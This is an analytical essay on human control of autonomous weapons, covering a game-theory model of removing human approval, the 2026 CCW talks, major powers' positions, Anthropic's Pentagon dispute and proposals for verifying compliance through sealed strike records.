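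Suppose two armies have agreed that a human must approve every engagement. An army that dropped the rule could fire sooner, keep fighting when jammers cut its radio links, and run more weapons with fewer people. Call the value of this advantage s, and assume that it hurts the enemy as much as it helps the user and cancels out if both sides have it. Attacking without approval also costs an army c, through mistakes that a human would have stopped. If s is 5 and c is 2, the results are:

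| | B keeps the human | B removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 3 |
| A removes the human | A: 3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by removing the human. A gets 3 instead of 0 if B keeps its human, and −2 instead of −5 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both remove the human and end up with −2, although each would have had 0 if both had kept the rule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and here it arises whenever s is greater than c. If c were 7, each army would do better keeping its human even if the other had removed its own, and neither would need a treaty.

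Something like this happened with landmines. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia, which borders all five, never did. In 2025 the five countries gave notice that they were leaving, because they did not want to face Russia without a weapon it was free to use.

### What removing the human costs the user

Armies may underestimate c. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot batteries' automation gained the coalition little and cost it three aircrew.

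An enemy can also learn to fool the software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach, undetected, a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted towards it and two who hid under a cardboard box. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will work on every copy until engineers fix the program.

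Two automated forces could also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Trading software showed a similar pattern on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. The fall in one important market ended after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, but there is no equivalent mechanism to pause two armies. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by RAND, an American research organisation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. That was only one game, and nobody has seen this kind of escalation between real armies.

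Speed probably outweighs these drawbacks when a crew has seconds to respond, the targets are missiles, and little else is nearby. A navy whose sailors had to approve each shot at a missile 2 km away would lose ships. Autonomy also helps drones withstand jamming in Ukraine, but much of the benefit is available while a human still chooses the target. The large rise in hit rates that Kateryna Bondar reported came from automatic navigation, at a time when operators still chose most targets.

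The risk of a mistaken attack probably outweighs the benefit of speed in planned strikes, which can usually wait for a proper review. That risk also matters more where friendly aircraft are common, and in a crisis before fighting starts, when one mistaken shot could begin a war.

However, an army doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes. Friendly fire kills its own soldiers, but a mistaken strike on a school mostly harms other people. The army may therefore find that s is greater than c and remove the human, even if the total harm far exceeds the military advantage.

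### The vote in October and the conference in November

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on members of the CCW, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

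The 163 votes overstate support for binding rules, since an "instrument" need not be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from midway through the November conference, and Jurist notes that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 30 days of negotiations over 2027 and 2028 on a protocol, which is a binding addition to the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft by the end of 2027. But any of the CCW's 128 members could block either plan. Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

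- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
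- By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is hearsay. But the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, published in The Jerusalem Post, also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

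The expert group now has two years to draft the instrument, and states will decide later whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding deal this year. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remains possible.

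Some campaigners want states to write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that campaigners called for this before the talks ended. No single state could then block the text. But the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably not join, and members would have the same fear that led Russia's neighbours to leave the landmine treaty.

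### Russia, the United States, China and Britain

Russia argues that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). On 5 June, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it, which reflects the fear of being the only state to keep the requirement.

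Trump does require military AI to be "controllable", which means someone can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". A commander would meet this standard by recalling a swarm after seeing that it had hit the wrong vehicles, so the standard requires at most a human on the loop.

The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September and to review it every year after that. Trump also revoked Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and the accompanying guidance, including a human-in-the-loop rule for nuclear decisions. The 2022 pledge with Britain and France does not depend on that guidance, and a classified annex that Trump ordered may contain a replacement. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, accuses the administration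 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Pentagon never had a general rule that people must approve targets, so Trump did not abolish one.

The new American targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported is a separate matter because it predates the memorandum. Using AI more to designate targets doesn't necessarily reduce human approvals, since an officer can still approve each target the software designates, but it does give that officer more to check.

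China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under its very narrow definition, such a weapon had to be lethal and indiscriminate, operate with no human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon like that, and China could support the ban while still fielding any autonomous weapon that a human could stop.

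Britain's policy leaves similar room for interpretation. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Ministers could therefore stop requiring people to approve individual targets and argue that the policy had not changed. Voters might be harder to persuade. Løvold cites a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The survey was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty.

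### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

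Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, "involved" could mean approving each target or approving a type of weapon years earlier. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement was more useful because it named one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The most practical step may be the channel for AI incidents that, according to Axios, Washington announced after an earlier summit in September. If an autonomous drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, a quick and credible explanation could help prevent a war.

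### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply military AI could also act as a check, by selling it on condition that a human stays in control. Anthropic tried something like this. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

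In September a federal appeals court upheld that designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

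The government reasonably worries that soldiers could die if a supplier switched off software during a battle. But the June memorandum goes further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Pentagon may still choose to keep a human in control, but it doesn't want a supplier to be able to require it.

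### One weapon, two modes

States have checked compliance with some arms treaties by photographing missile silos from satellites and sending inspectors to count the warheads on missiles. But a drone that needs an operator's approval before attacking can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the only difference may be a software setting. Inspectors who read the code can't know whether the army will change it after they leave. Few armies would let them read it anyway, since an enemy who learned how the software recognises targets could learn how to fool it.

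An attack may not reveal the setting either. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had hunted retreating fighters with drones and with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator, and many newspapers called this the first autonomous attack on people. But the panel didn't show that any particular Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Wreckage alone would probably not have shown whether an operator had chosen the target.

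### Sealed records of each attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Instead of inspecting the weapon, states would keep evidence that a human had made each decision. It would work roughly like this:

1. During each engagement, the system records what the operator saw, what the operator did and when.
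2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one frame of the video would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the video from it.
3. The state sends the hash to an international body and keeps the record secret.
4. If someone later questions the strike, the state shows inspectors the record, and they check that it still produces the same hash.

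An army therefore couldn't invent an operator after a scandal. It could still fake a record before sending the hash, or make no record at all. To find missing records, inspectors would have to compare the list of hashes with craters, wreckage and witnesses' videos. Even a genuine record proves only that someone approved the strike, but it would reveal an officer who spent only two seconds on each target before approving it. It would also give investigators the traceability that states removed from the CCW text in September.

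Inspectors wouldn't need to see every record. Suppose they examine ten random strikes a month. If an army has removed the human from half its strikes, the chance that all ten strikes in the sample had a human is 0.5¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. If it has removed the human from 5% of strikes, inspectors have a 40% chance each month of finding at least one violation, and will take two and a half months on average to find the first. At 1%, they will take more than ten months on average, but an army that cheats so rarely gains little.

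How quickly inspectors find cheating affects whether it pays. Take the results in the earlier table as monthly figures in a 12-month war. An army that secretly removes the human gains 3 a month for k months, until the enemy finds out and does the same. After that it loses 2 a month:

Total gain = 3k − 2(12 − k) = 5k − 24

Cheating benefits an army only if it stays hidden for about five months or more, so ten checks a month would deter most cheating large enough to be useful. But an army at war is unlikely to show outsiders its recent combat footage. If it opens the records only when the war ends, k is 12 and cheating greatly benefits the army. Sealed records would then help victims and courts more than they would reassure an enemy.

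### Inspections, reports and visible limits

Inspections after a suspicious attack need fewer visits than routine checks, but they work only if governments are willing to demand them and to admit the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The delay over Minab also shows that a government may be slow to publish findings about its own strike.

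National reports are easier to get. Each state could declare which of its weapons can attack without human approval, who may turn that capability on, and how often commanders have done so. American law already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and other governments could use that requirement as a model. A state could lie in its report, but leaks, captured equipment or its own soldiers' accounts could expose the lie.

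States could also limit features that outsiders can see or measure. The 1987 Soviet–American treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors didn't have to know how anyone planned to use them. For autonomous weapons, a treaty could cap how far a munition flies or how long it can circle, which engineers can estimate from its fuel or battery. It could also require a radio link on any munition that searches for targets for more than a few minutes. Without a link, no human can be in the loop after launch, though having one doesn't prove that anyone uses it.

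Limits on target types are harder to see. A warhead built to pierce armour works poorly against a crowd, but a small explosive drone can attack a truck or a person, depending on its software. Visible limits would also ban some weapons that armies would have used with a human in control, and allow short-range weapons that attack without human control. These limits work best for large munitions, because soldiers can turn cheap commercial drones into weapons in a workshop, and no inspectorate could examine them all.

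States sometimes obey a rule that nobody can check. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely kept to it. The Biological Weapons Convention has none either, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. Soviet leaders thought germ weapons were worth the risk, whereas few generals saw much use for a laser that blinds people. A rule requiring human approval of planned strikes on buildings is closer to the laser ban, because it would require little from an army except staff. Armies would be far more tempted to break a rule requiring human approval of every drone attack on a front line where signals are jammed.
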